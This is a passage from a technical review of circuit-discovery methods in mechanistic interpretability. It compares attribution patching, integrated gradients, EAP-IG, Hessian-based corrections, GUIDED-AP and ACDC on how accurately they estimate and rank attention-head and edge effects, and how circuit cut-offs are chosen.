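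The clearest published case of a missed component is Zhang and Wang's example of L4H11 (head 11 in layer 4), one of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. On the name-completion task, it ranks 7th by exact effect but 27th by estimate. Its estimate is 0.174, which is 4.4 times smaller than its exact effect of 0.765. A researcher who kept the 20 heads with the largest estimates would leave it out. Zhang and Wang's second-order correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th, which is high enough for a circuit of 20 heads but not for one of 10.

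They also report how many of the heads with the largest exact effects are in circuits of different sizes:

| Heads kept | Attribution patching | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 90% |
| 15 | 93% | 100% |
| 20 | 95% | 100% |
| 26 | 96% | 100% |

For circuits of 15, 20 or 26 heads, attribution patching misses exactly one head. It must be L4H11, which belongs in all three circuits but has an estimate too low for any of them. Zhang and Wang say that correcting L4H11's estimate explains the improvement at all four sizes, including ten heads. That can't be right for the ten-head circuit, because L4H11 still ranks 12th after the correction, so the improvement there must come from another head.

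Recall here is 95%, but the one missing head has the seventh-largest effect. Verification would have found it easily, because measuring the first 27 heads on the estimated list, rather than 26, recovers all of the top 26 by exact effect.

The rank correlation over all heads would not have revealed the problem either. Suppose the estimates put all 144 heads in the right order except for one that drops from 7th to 27th. That head is now in the wrong order relative to 20 others, out of 10,296 pairs in total, so the Kendall correlation is

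$$\tau = 1 - \frac{2 \times 20}{10{,}296} = 0.996 .$$

If the head dropped to last place, the correlation would still be 0.97, because a single head is in only 143 of the pairs.

The correlations that Zhang and Wang report for this model and task are much lower, at 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after it. A value of 0.568 means about 2,200 pairs are in the wrong order, and most of these pairs necessarily exclude L4H11. (These correlations seem to come from a different set of scores, since that ranking has a perfect top ten.) A correction can thus recover an important head and leave the overall correlation almost unchanged.

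Zhang and Wang consider L4H11 typical of heads with large activations on the clean prompt. They say these heads change a lot when patched and that attribution patching tends to underestimate their effects. This is consistent with the error growing with the size of the patch, but the case study covers only this head.

### Effects that disappear in the average

A component can also be missing from the results because its exact effect is large on a few prompts but small on average. Kramár and colleagues saw a few such components, including some that responded only to one particular name. Their name-completion set has 30 clean prompts, each paired with four corrupted ones, so a component with an effect of 0.6 on one clean prompt and none on the others has an average effect of 0.02.

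An estimate that is accurate on every pair will also average 0.02, so improving the gradient will not move the component up the list. The low score is appropriate if the researcher wants the components that the model uses for name completion in general, but misleading if the question is how the model handles that one prompt.

Effects of opposite sign can also disappear when averaged. To measure this, Kramár and colleagues define a cancellation ratio for each component,

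$$1 - \frac{\left|\sum_x \Delta_i(x)\right|}{\sum_x \left|\Delta_i(x)\right|} ,$$

where $\Delta_i(x)$ is the exact effect on prompt pair $x$. The ratio is 0 if all the effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. If a component raises the metric by 0.5 on three-quarters of the pairs and lowers it by 0.5 on the rest, its average effect is 0.25 and its ratio is 0.5. They found that such cancellation happens often across the name-completion prompts. The subsampling bound doesn't detect these components on a set of prompts, because it limits only the average signed effect.

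Measuring the component's exact effect on individual pairs shows which problem caused a low score. If the exact effect is large on a pair where the estimate is small, attribution patching has missed the component. If the estimated and exact effects agree on each pair and only the average is small, averaging has hidden the component. Keeping the score for each pair, or at least the largest score, preserves this information without extra forward passes.

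Averaging also corrects some of the misses that near-cancellation causes on single pairs. With a larger and more varied set of prompts, attribution patching is therefore less likely to overlook a generally important component, but more likely to give a specialised one a low score. Even exact effects for every component cover only the prompts tested. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that activation patching doesn't support claims about the model's behaviour on other kinds of prompt, where different components may matter.

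## Whether better effect sizes give a better ranking

More accurate effect estimates don't necessarily give a more accurate ranking. Suppose two components have exact effects of 1.00 and 0.90, and attribution patching estimates 2.00 and 1.80. A correction that changes the estimates to 0.94 and 0.96 removes 94% of the error but puts the components in the wrong order. Halving the original estimates, as with estimator P, would remove all of the error without changing the order. A correction can improve a ranking only if it fixes errors that differ between components, and it changes a circuit only if it moves a component across the cut-off.

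### Averaging the slope along one component's path

Attribution patching uses the slope of the metric at the start of the patch. Integrated gradients, a method that researchers first used to score input tokens, uses the average slope over the whole patch. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

$$\Delta_i = \int_0^1 \nabla_{a_i} M(a_i + t\,\delta_i) \cdot \delta_i \, dt ,$$

so the true average gives the exact effect. In practice, a researcher computes the gradient at $S$ points between the clean and corrupted activations and averages the results. For the saturated attention head described earlier, the exact change in attention weight was −0.498 and the linear estimate was −0.015. Five slopes, one from the middle of each fifth of the path, give −0.498.

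This version of integrated gradients takes more computation than the exact patching it approximates. Each path changes only one component, so every component needs its own $S$ forward and backward passes. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B and ten points per path, Zhang and Wang count 10,240 backward passes per prompt, which they estimate at 25 GPU-days per task. Exact patching of the same heads takes 1,024 forward passes. The method is therefore mainly useful as a reference for how accurate a gradient method can be, which is how Zhang and Wang use it.

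### EAP-IG follows the input

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, introduced a much cheaper version called EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). It moves the model's input instead of a single component. With $x$ and $x'$ for the token embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens at the input) of the clean and corrupted prompts, the score of an edge is

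$$\hat{\Delta}^{\text{IG}}_{u \to v} = (a_u' - a_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\text{in}(v)} M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right).$$

The same $m$ runs give the gradients for every edge. Hanna and colleagues use five steps, so the method takes about five times as long as plain attribution patching, however many edges the model has.

Adding more steps does not make EAP-IG converge on the exact effect of a single edge, because a blended input changes every activation at once. Suppose the metric is the product $xy$ of two activations, and both fall steadily from 1 to 0 as the input moves from clean to corrupted. Patching $x$ alone changes the metric from 1 to 0, so its exact effect is −1. The slope with respect to $x$ is $y$, which equals 1 on the clean run, so attribution patching correctly estimates −1. EAP-IG averages the slope over the blended inputs, where $y$ falls from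 1 to 0, so the average slope is 0.5 and the estimate is −0.5.

The blended inputs do reveal effects that the clean run misses because its slopes are close to zero. For example, a saturated head becomes responsive partway along the path. KL divergence also becomes usable as a metric, because its gradient is zero only at the clean input.

Hanna and colleagues tested their method against exact patching of all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 Small on six tasks, and the results differ between measures:

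- The Pearson correlation with the exact effects was above 0.8 on every task, and higher than that of plain edge attribution patching.
- The estimation error was not consistently lower, and the difference between the two methods was tiny compared with the errors themselves.
- The Kendall correlation over all edges was significantly worse.
- The overlap with the exact top $n$ was generally better only for $n$ below about 50.

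These findings are compatible because the Pearson correlation depends mostly on the few largest effects, while the Kendall correlation depends mostly on the many unimportant edges. The top 50 edges are 0.15% of the total. EAP-IG seems to rank the most important edges better and the less important ones worse, without making the effect sizes reliably more accurate.

A rough average of slopes can have this effect. Hanna and colleagues also tried averaging just the clean and corrupted gradients, and EAP-IG produced clearly better circuits than this two-point average on only one of the six tasks. For the saturated head, the two-point average gives −0.757, which is 52% too large. The second head in the earlier comparison has an exact effect of −0.231 and a two-point estimate of −0.223. Attribution patching ranked the saturated head far below the second one. The two-point average correctly ranks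 it first, although the estimate of its effect is still badly wrong.

### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang keep each component's own path but use more information about its starting point. Their correction adds the quadratic term of the Taylor expansion to the linear estimate:

$$\hat{\Delta}_i^{\text{HVP}} = \nabla_{a_i} M \cdot \delta_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_i^{\top} H_i\, \delta_i .$$

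HVP stands for Hessian-vector product. The formula needs only $H_i\delta_i$ rather than the whole Hessian, so it takes one more backward pass than attribution patching. The correction is exact when the curvature is constant. In the earlier neuron example, it changes the estimate from −0.9 to the exact value, −0.675.

It works poorly for the saturated head, because the curve is nearly flat at the start and its curvature there is small too. One correction changes the estimate from −0.015 to −0.059, still far from −0.498. The multi-step version, MS-HVP, divides the patch into $K$ equal steps and recomputes both terms at the start of each:

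$$\hat{\Delta}_i^{\text{MS}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ \nabla_{a_i} M(a_{i,k-1}) \cdot \frac{\delta_i}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\, \delta_i^{\top} H(a_{i,k-1})\, \delta_i \right], \qquad a_{i,k-1} = a_i + \tfrac{k-1}{K}\,\delta_i .$$

The upper limit on the remaining error falls from $L_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert^3/6$ to $L_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert^3/(6K^2)$, so five steps reduce the limit by a factor of 25. For the saturated head, the estimates are:

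| Estimate | Backward passes | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | −0.015 |
| HVP, one step | 2 | −0.059 |
| HVP, two steps | 4 | −0.338 |
| HVP, three steps | 6 | −0.449 |
| HVP, five steps | 10 | −0.488 |
| Integrated gradients, five midpoints | 5 | −0.498 |
| Exact effect | – | −0.498 |

Adding the quadratic term in a single step can also make an estimate worse. Suppose the gap between the two attention scores moves from 2 to −4. The weight falls from 0.881 to 0.018, an exact change of −0.863, and attribution patching estimates −0.630. With the quadratic term, the estimate becomes −2.069, which is impossible because a weight that starts at 0.881 can't fall by more than 0.881. The estimate is too large because it applies the large curvature at the starting point to the whole change, while the actual curvature soon shrinks and then changes sign. Dividing the change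 into five steps gives −0.884.

### How much the sizes improve

Zhang and Wang tested their own method on fourteen combinations of model and task. The figures below are top-5 relative errors, which cover only the five heads with the largest exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | HVP, one step | HVP, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
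| GPT-2 Small, name completion | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

Five steps of the correction remove 82% of the error on name completion in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 6% on the factual task in Gemma-2-9B. In Pythia-410M, the error more than doubles after one step, which Zhang and Wang attribute to patches too large for a single expansion. After five steps, it is slightly below its original level.

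These results are weaker than the text's main claim that one step reduces the top-5 relative error for heads by 72–90%. Across the fourteen cases, the median reduction is about 26%, and only one case reaches 72%. That case is the greater-than task in Gemma-2-2B, where the error falls from 7.4% to 0.6%, but according to a note to the same results, Gemma's tokenizer splits the two-digit numbers the task relies on.

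The larger percentages match a different measure, the median error over all heads and prompts. In Pythia-410M, for example, this median falls by 72%, from 4.1% to 1.1%. A typical head has a small effect and often a small patch, so a quadratic approximation works well for it. The heads with the largest effects tend to need larger patches, where the cubic remainder matters more. For neurons patched after their activation function, even the median hardly changes, falling from 4.3% to 4.0% in Pythia-410M, because it was already low.

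Some of the remaining error doesn't look like approximation error. Integrated gradients and multi-step HVP should both approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. On the factual task in Gemma-2-2B, they agree closely with each other but are far from the exact effects, with errors of 40.6% and 40.7%. In Gemma-2-9B, going from one step to five reduces the upper bound on the remainder 25-fold, yet the error changes by less than 0.1 percentage points. A mismatch between the intervention that the gradients describe and the one used for the exact measurements would produce this pattern. If there was such a mismatch, these figures understate how well the correction works, but adding more steps would not fix the mismatch.

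### What happens to the ranking

For six cases, Zhang and Wang also rank the heads by their scores averaged over prompts. The last column below shows how many of the exact top five heads each method recovers, with attribution patching first and one-step HVP second. These counts follow from the published NDCG@5 values if, as before, every head in the top five gets equal credit.

| Model and task | Top-5 relative error | Kendall correlation | Top five recovered |
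|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, name completion | 18.1% → 12.0% | 0.568 → 0.567 | 5 → 5 |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1% → 33.8% | 0.687 → 0.689 | 5 → 5 |
| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3% → 47.5% | 0.350 → 0.352 | 5 → 3 |
| Pythia-410M, greater-than | 35.7% → 25.6% | 0.582 → 0.585 | 5 → 4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, name completion | 16.5% → 9.1% | 0.650 → 0.654 | 4 → 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.7% → 43.2% | 0.719 → 0.734 | 5 → 4 |

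The global order barely changes in any of the six cases, even when the error falls by almost half. In the five cases where the error falls, the number of top-five heads correctly recovered rises by one in one case, falls by one in two and stays the same in two. On the factual task in Gemma-2-2B, the correction recovers one fewer of the top five heads but raises the number recovered from the top ten from seven to eight. In this sample, a smaller error therefore doesn't reliably indicate that the top of the averaged ranking has improved.

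The results look better when Zhang and Wang rank the heads separately for each prompt. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 Small, the average overlap with the exact top five is 70.1% for attribution patching, 72.5% for one-step HVP and 83.2% for five steps. Five steps therefore find about two-thirds of a head more per prompt than attribution patching. They also raise the overlap in the top twenty from 49.1% to 53.8%. The nearly flat Kendall correlations above are for one step, so they do not contradict this result.

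It is still unclear how much of the gain comes from better approximation. Integrated gradients with ten points per head reaches only 73.0% on the same task, although it takes as much computation as five-step HVP and should approach the same exact effects. The methods' top-5 relative errors are 33.0% and 23.3%, but the difference isn't statistically significant (p = 0.18). In Pythia-410M, the overlap is 76.0% for attribution patching and about 80% for all three corrections.

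A correction can improve the rankings on individual prompts but worsen the ranking averaged over them. One-step HVP raises the overlap on individual greater-than prompts in Pythia-410M from 76.0% to 80.4%, but loses a correct head from the top five of the averaged ranking. A researcher who wants a circuit for the whole task should therefore test a correction on the averaged ranking.

The clearest case where effect sizes improved but the ranking had little room for improvement involves features. Zhang and Wang applied sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features with only a few active at once, to two layers of GPT-2 Small. For about 2,500 features per layer, the HVP correction reduced the mean absolute error by 81% and 86%. But attribution patching already had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects, so a researcher who only wanted a list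 of important features would gain very little from the correction.

### The price of a second-order correction

Zhang and Wang describe two ways of computing HVP with very different costs. In one, a single product covers all components, and the corrections for every component take 2.2 seconds per prompt in Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching alone. But the component's share of a joint product also includes its interactions with all the others:

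$$\delta_i^{\top}(H\delta)_i = \delta_i^{\top}H_{ii}\,\delta_i + \sum_{j \neq i} \delta_i^{\top}H_{ij}\,\delta_j .$$

Only the first term belongs in the correction, because a component's exact effect comes from patching it alone. Zhang and Wang similarly object that all-at-once integrated gradients mixes in interactions between components.

Computing the first term alone generally takes a separate Hessian-vector product for each component. The running times for the larger models, 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours per task, are more consistent with this than with two backward passes for each of 50 to 200 prompts. Each product requires a forward pass and two backward passes, whereas measuring the exact effect requires one forward pass. Zhang and colleagues found that one Hessian-vector product on Qwen3-8B took as long as about 15 exact measurements, partly because they could run the exact measurements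 in batches.

Correcting only the components that look unreliable takes less compute. Zhang and Wang chose these components with their reliability score and obtained 97% of the full improvement on GPT-2 Small's name-completion task with 28% of the compute. In Pythia-410M, a stricter threshold flagged only 7% of components, but correcting them reduced the median error by 10% rather than 72%. In either case, if each correction requires its own product, a researcher could measure the flagged components exactly with less compute.

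### Learning the errors from exact measurements

If exact measurements are cheap, a researcher can also use them to correct components that they have not measured. This is the idea of GUIDED-AP, the method that Zhang and colleagues propose. Many components' errors on a single prompt often have the same sign, so a small sample can reveal a correction for the rest. For the neurons in one layer, the procedure is:

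1. Estimate every neuron's effect with attribution patching and divide the neurons into eight equal groups by the absolute size of the estimate.
2. Measure the exact effects of 64 neurons, eight from each group, and calculate the error of each estimate.
3. Measure the 192 neurons with the largest estimates among those that remain.
4. Keep the exact effects of all 256 measured neurons, and add the median error of the first 64 to every other estimate.

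Suppose the unmeasured estimates have errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and −0.01, and the sample gives the correct median of 0.02. Adding 0.02 to every estimate reduces the total absolute error from 0.09 to 0.05. Three estimates improve, one stays equally accurate and one gets worse.

The sample has to be representative. Zhang and colleagues tried using the median error of the 256 neurons with the largest estimates instead, which avoids the need for a separate sample. This made the estimates worse than no correction in eight of nine combinations of model and task, and nearly doubled the error on name completion in Gemma-2-9B. Neurons with large estimates tend to have different errors from the rest.

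In its developers' own evaluation on Gemma-2-9B, GUIDED-AP lowered the mean absolute error by 17% on name completion, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement, compared with spending the same time exactly measuring the effects with the largest estimates. On two larger Qwen3 models, the reductions were between 11% and 24%. In each Gemma task, GUIDED-AP had lower error on at least 96 of 100 prompts.

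At least three-quarters of a layer's errors had the same sign in only 43% to 51% of the Gemma cases, which is less often than the motivation for the method might suggest. A constant can still help when a smaller majority of the errors share a sign, provided the median error is clearly different from zero.

A shared error could come from rounding, since every exact effect subtracts the same clean-run metric and any rounding error in that metric shifts all the effects equally. To test this, Zhang and colleagues recomputed the final readout at higher precision for both the sample and the reference effects, while the rest of the model still ran at ordinary precision. The gains on Gemma were nearly unchanged, at 16%, 25% and 20%, so rounding in the readout is not the main cause.

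They also compared GUIDED-AP with the other corrections on a smaller set of Gemma prompts. The table shows the results for name completion, measured as the summed absolute error divided by the summed absolute effects. HVP and integrated gradients corrected only the 256 neurons with the largest estimates.

| Method | Error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Exact measurement of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
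| HVP, one step | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| HVP, five steps | 1.31% | 169.2 |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 147.1 |
| GUIDED-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact measurement of every neuron | 0% | 125.2 |

Correcting 256 neurons with five-step HVP took longer than measuring all 14,336 neurons exactly. Two of the three researchers behind this comparison also developed HVP, so they had no obvious reason to make it look slow. The timings depend on the implementation and hardware, but they show that using derivatives to correct each component's estimate can take longer than measuring the component exactly.

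### Why a constant leaves the top components in place

The lower error did not improve the ranking of the top components. Recall of the ten largest effects was nearly perfect with verification alone, and it stayed that way with GUIDED-AP. This is partly because the top components already have exact values, so the constant does not affect them.

Adding the same constant to all signed scores preserves their signed order. Their order by absolute value can change, because a positive constant moves positive scores away from zero and negative scores towards it, and a negative constant does the reverse. Two scores of opposite sign can swap places only if their absolute values differ by less than twice the constant's size. With a constant of 0.05, scores of 0.50 and −0.52 become 0.55 and −0.47 and swap places, while scores of 0.50 and −0.70 become 0.55 and −0.65 and keep their order. Two scores with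 the same sign keep their order unless the constant pushes one of them past zero.

For neurons, the constant is usually tiny compared with the largest effects, but it applies to thousands of estimates. A shift of 0.0001 in 14,000 estimates can change the summed error by up to 1.4 without moving any neuron into or out of the top ten. The improvement is therefore useful for adding up the effects of a layer's neurons, but almost irrelevant for finding the most important ones.

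### Correcting averages over many prompts

A second form of GUIDED-AP, for attention heads, corrects the estimate of each head's average effect over many prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts for each task, averaged the errors separately for each head, and added this average to the head's mean estimate on 100 new prompts. Because these corrections differ between heads, they can change the heads' order, unlike a single constant.

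On factual completion, calibration lowered the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with uncorrected attribution patching. It covered only 13% and 18% of the heads, so a small group of heads must have accounted for most of the error. But on name completion in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. Neither model showed a statistically established gain on subject–verb agreement.

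Zhang and colleagues suspect that selection bias explains the case that got worse. They measured the heads with the largest estimates on each calibration prompt, so a head's measured errors come mainly from prompts where its estimate was large. Suppose a head's error is +0.10 on the quarter of prompts where its estimate is large and −0.02 on the rest. Its average error is +0.01. If calibration includes only the prompts with large estimates, the method adds 0.10 and leaves an average error of −0.09, nine times the original size. In general, a correction reduces the average error only if it has the same sign as that error and is less than twice as large.

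Even the large improvement on factual completion brought no established gain in recall of the top ten heads. In a related experiment, Zhang and colleagues used random probes of the curvature, instead of exact measurements, to predict which heads had the largest errors, and then verified those heads. In one setting for name completion in Qwen3-8B, the mean error fell by 11%, but top-ten recall also fell, from 99.2% to 97.0%. Verifying the heads with the largest expected errors is a sensible way to reduce the mean error, but it can leave heads with large effects unmeasured.

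Even where the calibration improved the averages, Zhang and colleagues project that an analysis would need between about 500 and 2,700 prompts before calibration became a better use of compute than verification. For a study of a hundred prompts, direct measurement was the better choice in every case.

### Changing how gradients pass through the model

Two other methods change the backward pass of attribution patching and still need little compute. Relevance patching (RelP), from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, replaces the gradients with propagation coefficients, which use different rules to pass scores back through the network. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it works at a different level of detail, and Zhang and colleagues did not test it either, so neither group's experiments show whether it improves the estimated sizes or the ranking of single-component effects.

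They did test GIM, a method from Edin and colleagues that changes the gradient through the softmax in attention. When one attention weight falls, the others rise, and the information they bring in can partly make up for the loss. The ordinary gradient includes this compensation, which makes some components' scores small, so GIM removes the term that accounts for it.

In Zhang and Wang's tests, this usually made estimates of the largest effects less accurate. The top-five relative error was significantly worse than attribution patching's in 12 of 13 cases, rising from 18% to 55% for name completion in GPT-2 Small. Overlap with the exact top five and top ten was lower in 17 of 18 comparisons. Top-five overlap fell most on the factual task in Llama-3.1-8B, from 46% to 24%. In a separate test on Pythia-410M, GIM improved the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. As with HVP, better estimates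 for the typical head did not imply better estimates for the most important heads.

The published rankings by average score are harder to interpret. For name completion in Pythia-410M and factual completion in Gemma-2-2B, every ranking measure is identical for GIM and attribution patching to three decimal places. This could happen if GIM multiplied all scores by the same factor, but then it would not have lost top heads on individual prompts. The average rankings and the results on individual prompts probably do not come from the same scores.

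These results come from the developers of a competing method, who adapted their implementation of GIM from its public code. The developers also judge GIM by a standard it was not meant to satisfy, since Edin and colleagues designed it to find edges for faithful circuits. When a researcher patches one head, the attention weights redistribute, so the compensation is part of that head's exact effect. A score that excludes this compensation may be further from the exact effect and still be useful for predicting what happens when many components change together.

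## Choosing a cut-off from approximate scores

After scoring every component, with or without corrections, the researcher has to decide which ones to include in the circuit. The cut-off can be a fixed number of components $k$, a minimum score, or a faithfulness target. With a faithfulness target, the researcher adds components in order of score until the circuit is faithful enough. These rules depend on different properties of the scores, so estimates that are good enough for one rule may not be good enough for another.

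### What each rule requires of the scores

A fixed $k$ requires only that the approximate scores separate the top $k$ components from the rest. *Beyond Patching* describes the usual practice, in which a circuit of size $k$ is the first $k$ entries of the ranking. Errors smaller than half the gap between the $k$th and $(k+1)$th scores don't change the selection, and neither does doubling every score. But the rule always returns $k$ components, however many the behaviour depends on.

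A minimum score requires the right sizes, at least near the minimum. If the minimum is $t$, component $i$ is certain to end up on the correct side when

$$|\hat{\Delta}_i - \Delta_i| < |\Delta_i - t| .$$

With a minimum of 0.5, the closest exact effect in the six-component example is component 3's 0.60, so errors below 0.10 cannot change the circuit, but doubling every score can. However, each component's membership depends only on its own score, so a component whose estimate falls below the minimum drops out without another taking its place.

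With a faithfulness target, the scores only determine the order in which components are considered. A joint intervention at each step tests whether the circuit is large enough, so the sizes of the estimates don't matter. A bad order can still produce a circuit that is too large or contains the wrong components.

The table applies the rules to estimators P, Q and R. The last row assumes that the effects are additive, with a total of 3.03, and that the researcher wants a circuit that accounts for at least 75% of that total.

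| Rule | Exact effects | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Top 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Minimum of 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 75% of the total effect | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 4, 5 |

P, which doubles every effect, selects the wrong components only when the cut-off is a minimum score, which admits two extra components. Q selects the wrong components only at the top 4, where the choice is between effects of 0.30 and 0.28. R selects the wrong components with every cut-off. This error is hardest to notice with the faithfulness target, because R's circuit omits the third most important component but still reaches 79% of the total effect, the same as the correct circuit.

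Verification would remove the two extra components from P's circuit, but it would not restore component 3 to R's.

### ACDC's threshold

ACDC also uses a minimum, but applies it to measured effects. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Start with all the model's edges and visit the components from the output back to the input.
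2. At each component, temporarily remove one incoming edge by giving it its corrupted value.
3. Measure how much the removal raises the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's.
4. If the rise is below the threshold $\tau$, leave the edge out permanently. Otherwise, put it back.

With $D(H)$ for the divergence of the current circuit $H$, the test for edge $e$ is

$$D(H \setminus e) - D(H) < \tau .$$

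Apart from accuracy, ACDC differs from a minimum on estimated scores because it tests each edge with all the earlier removals still in place. If either of two edges is enough to carry a name to the output, both can correctly score near zero, and a minimum score drops both. ACDC removes the first edge it tests but keeps the second, because removing both would destroy the behaviour. The order of testing therefore determines which edge is kept. Conmy and colleagues treat this order as a setting and found that it affected the results in one of their experiments.

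The threshold doesn't limit the circuit's final divergence either. Each removal can add almost $\tau$, so after $n$ removals the divergence is only guaranteed to be below $n\tau$. For the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small. With $\tau = 0.01$, nearly 32,000 removals would give a limit of about 320, which is too high to be useful even if most removals change almost nothing.

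*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares $\tau$ with the total divergence $D(H \setminus e)$ rather than the rise, so $\tau$ does cap the final divergence. The same $\tau$ can therefore produce very different circuits, depending on which formula the software implements.

Researchers can discard edges whose approximate scores fall below a threshold, then run ACDC on the rest. Syed and colleagues did this on the docstring task, using edge attribution patching for the first stage, and recovered the hand-traced circuit better than with attribution patching alone. However, they varied this threshold and ACDC's independently, which gave the combination many more chances to produce a good result, and researchers can't tell from the comparison which pair of thresholds to choose for a new task. ACDC also can't restore an edge that the first stage discarded.

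### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

A threshold is in the same units as its metric. A threshold of 0.1 is about 3% of a logit difference of 3.0, but 20% of a logit difference of 0.5. It also isn't comparable across metrics, since a difference in probabilities can't exceed 1 and a KL divergence has no upper limit. Dividing the scores by the full model's metric removes differences of scale between tasks, but not differences in how the effects are distributed. If one model spreads a behaviour over ten times as many edges as another, each edge's share of the effect is about a tenth as large, and a threshold that suits the second model could exclude every edge in the first.

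Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) ran into this kind of problem in *IPE*. Their method measures the effects of whole paths from input to output, and extends a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of $10^{-4}$ on name completion in GPT-2 Small, it found 97.5% of the components and 47.6% of the edges in the hand-traced circuit. They used what they learned about the threshold there to set up the search in Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, but the resulting circuits were only somewhat better than random ones. They suspect the search found too few edges and suggest lowering the threshold, but don't report testing this.

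*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* avoids the problem by sweeping over thresholds for ACDC, with a separate sweep for subject–verb agreement. Its results suggest that a fixed $k$ doesn't carry over between methods. In models with more than 160 million parameters, ACDC's circuits recovered 79–99% of the full model's accuracy, while circuits of the same size from EAP-IG, the method that averages gradients over blended inputs, recovered 2–15%. The comparison favours ACDC because the sweep selected those sizes for ACDC's circuits. EAP-IG may need more edges to reach the same accuracy, but a researcher who took $k$ from an ACDC study and used it with EAP-IG would get a circuit that recovers little of the model's accuracy.

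### Components that oppose the behaviour

Some components lower the logit of the correct answer, as the negative name movers do in GPT-2 Small's name-completion circuit. Ranking by absolute value keeps these components if their effects are large, while ranking by signed contribution puts them last.

Suppose six components contribute +1.0, +0.7, +0.6, +0.5, +0.5 and +0.4 to the logit difference, and two others contribute −0.9 and −0.8. The full model's logit difference is 2.0. If the contributions add up, circuits of four components give:

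| How the researcher picks four | Contributions | Logit difference | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute values | +1.0, −0.9, −0.8, +0.7 | 0.0 | 0% |
| Largest signed values | +1.0, +0.7, +0.6, +0.5 | 2.8 | 140% |
| Three largest positive values, then the largest absolute value left | +1.0, +0.7, +0.6, −0.9 | 1.4 | 70% |

The absolute ranking correctly identifies the four largest effects, but the resulting circuit does not favor the right answer. The signed ranking produces a circuit that outperforms the model it is meant to explain. Neither ranking is wrong, because they suit different goals. A researcher who wants to know what produces the right answer needs the supporting components, while one who wants to explain everything that shapes the model's answer also needs the opposing ones.

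Exact interventions still require a cut-off. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC couldn't recover the negative heads when it used the logit difference, because removing those heads improves that metric. With KL divergence, which measures any change in the output, ACDC recovered them only at very small thresholds.

### Averaging over prompts and positions

Kramár and colleagues take absolute values before averaging the estimates but after averaging the exact effects, so a component can meet a minimum score before verification and miss it afterwards. For example, if the minimum is 1, a component with effects of +2 and −2 on two prompt pairs would be added to the circuit with an estimated score of 2, then removed after verification with an exact score of 0.

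Averaging absolute values also stops noise from cancelling. Suppose a component has no effect, but its estimates are scattered roughly normally around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The average absolute value settles near 0.08, however many prompt pairs the researcher adds, while the signed average over 100 pairs is typically within about 0.01 of zero. A cut-off of 0.05 would therefore admit all such components if applied to the average absolute value, and almost none if applied to the signed average.

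The same choice arises within a single prompt when a researcher adds up an edge's scores over token positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of ranking edges for name completion in GPT-2 Small. One added absolute scores over positions and prompts. The other added signed scores over positions first, so that an edge with +100 at one word and −100 at another scored zero. Of the top 1% of edges, 17.1% differed between the two rankings, compared with 3.9% between rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the data.

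Adding absolute scores has its own bias, because an edge with small effects at many positions can outrank one with a large effect at a single position. When Haklay and colleagues used each edge's largest score in a prompt instead of the sum, 17.5% of the edges in the top 1% changed. These comparisons use only estimates, so they show how much the ranking depends on the method of combining scores, but not which ranking is closer to the exact effects.

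The researchers solve this by scoring and selecting edges separately at each position. When prompts differ in length, they label groups of tokens by their role, such as the subject of the sentence, and match the groups across prompts. On the greater-than task, the position-specific circuits achieved similar faithfulness with far fewer edges, since keeping an edge no longer meant keeping it at every position.

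### Areas over all circuit sizes

A comparison of methods at one cut-off may depend more on the cut-off than on the scores. Researchers often avoid this by comparing whole curves. If a reference circuit exists, they can report the area under a ROC curve like those Syed and colleagues plotted. This area measures how well a method's scores separate the components in the circuit from the rest, without depending on a single cut-off.

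The area under the ROC curve doesn't measure how many wrong edges the resulting circuit would contain. The reference circuit for name completion has 1,041 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges. Suppose a cut-off recovers 80% of these edges and wrongly includes only 3% of the others, which is an excellent point on a ROC curve. The resulting circuit would have about 830 correct edges and 930 wrong ones.

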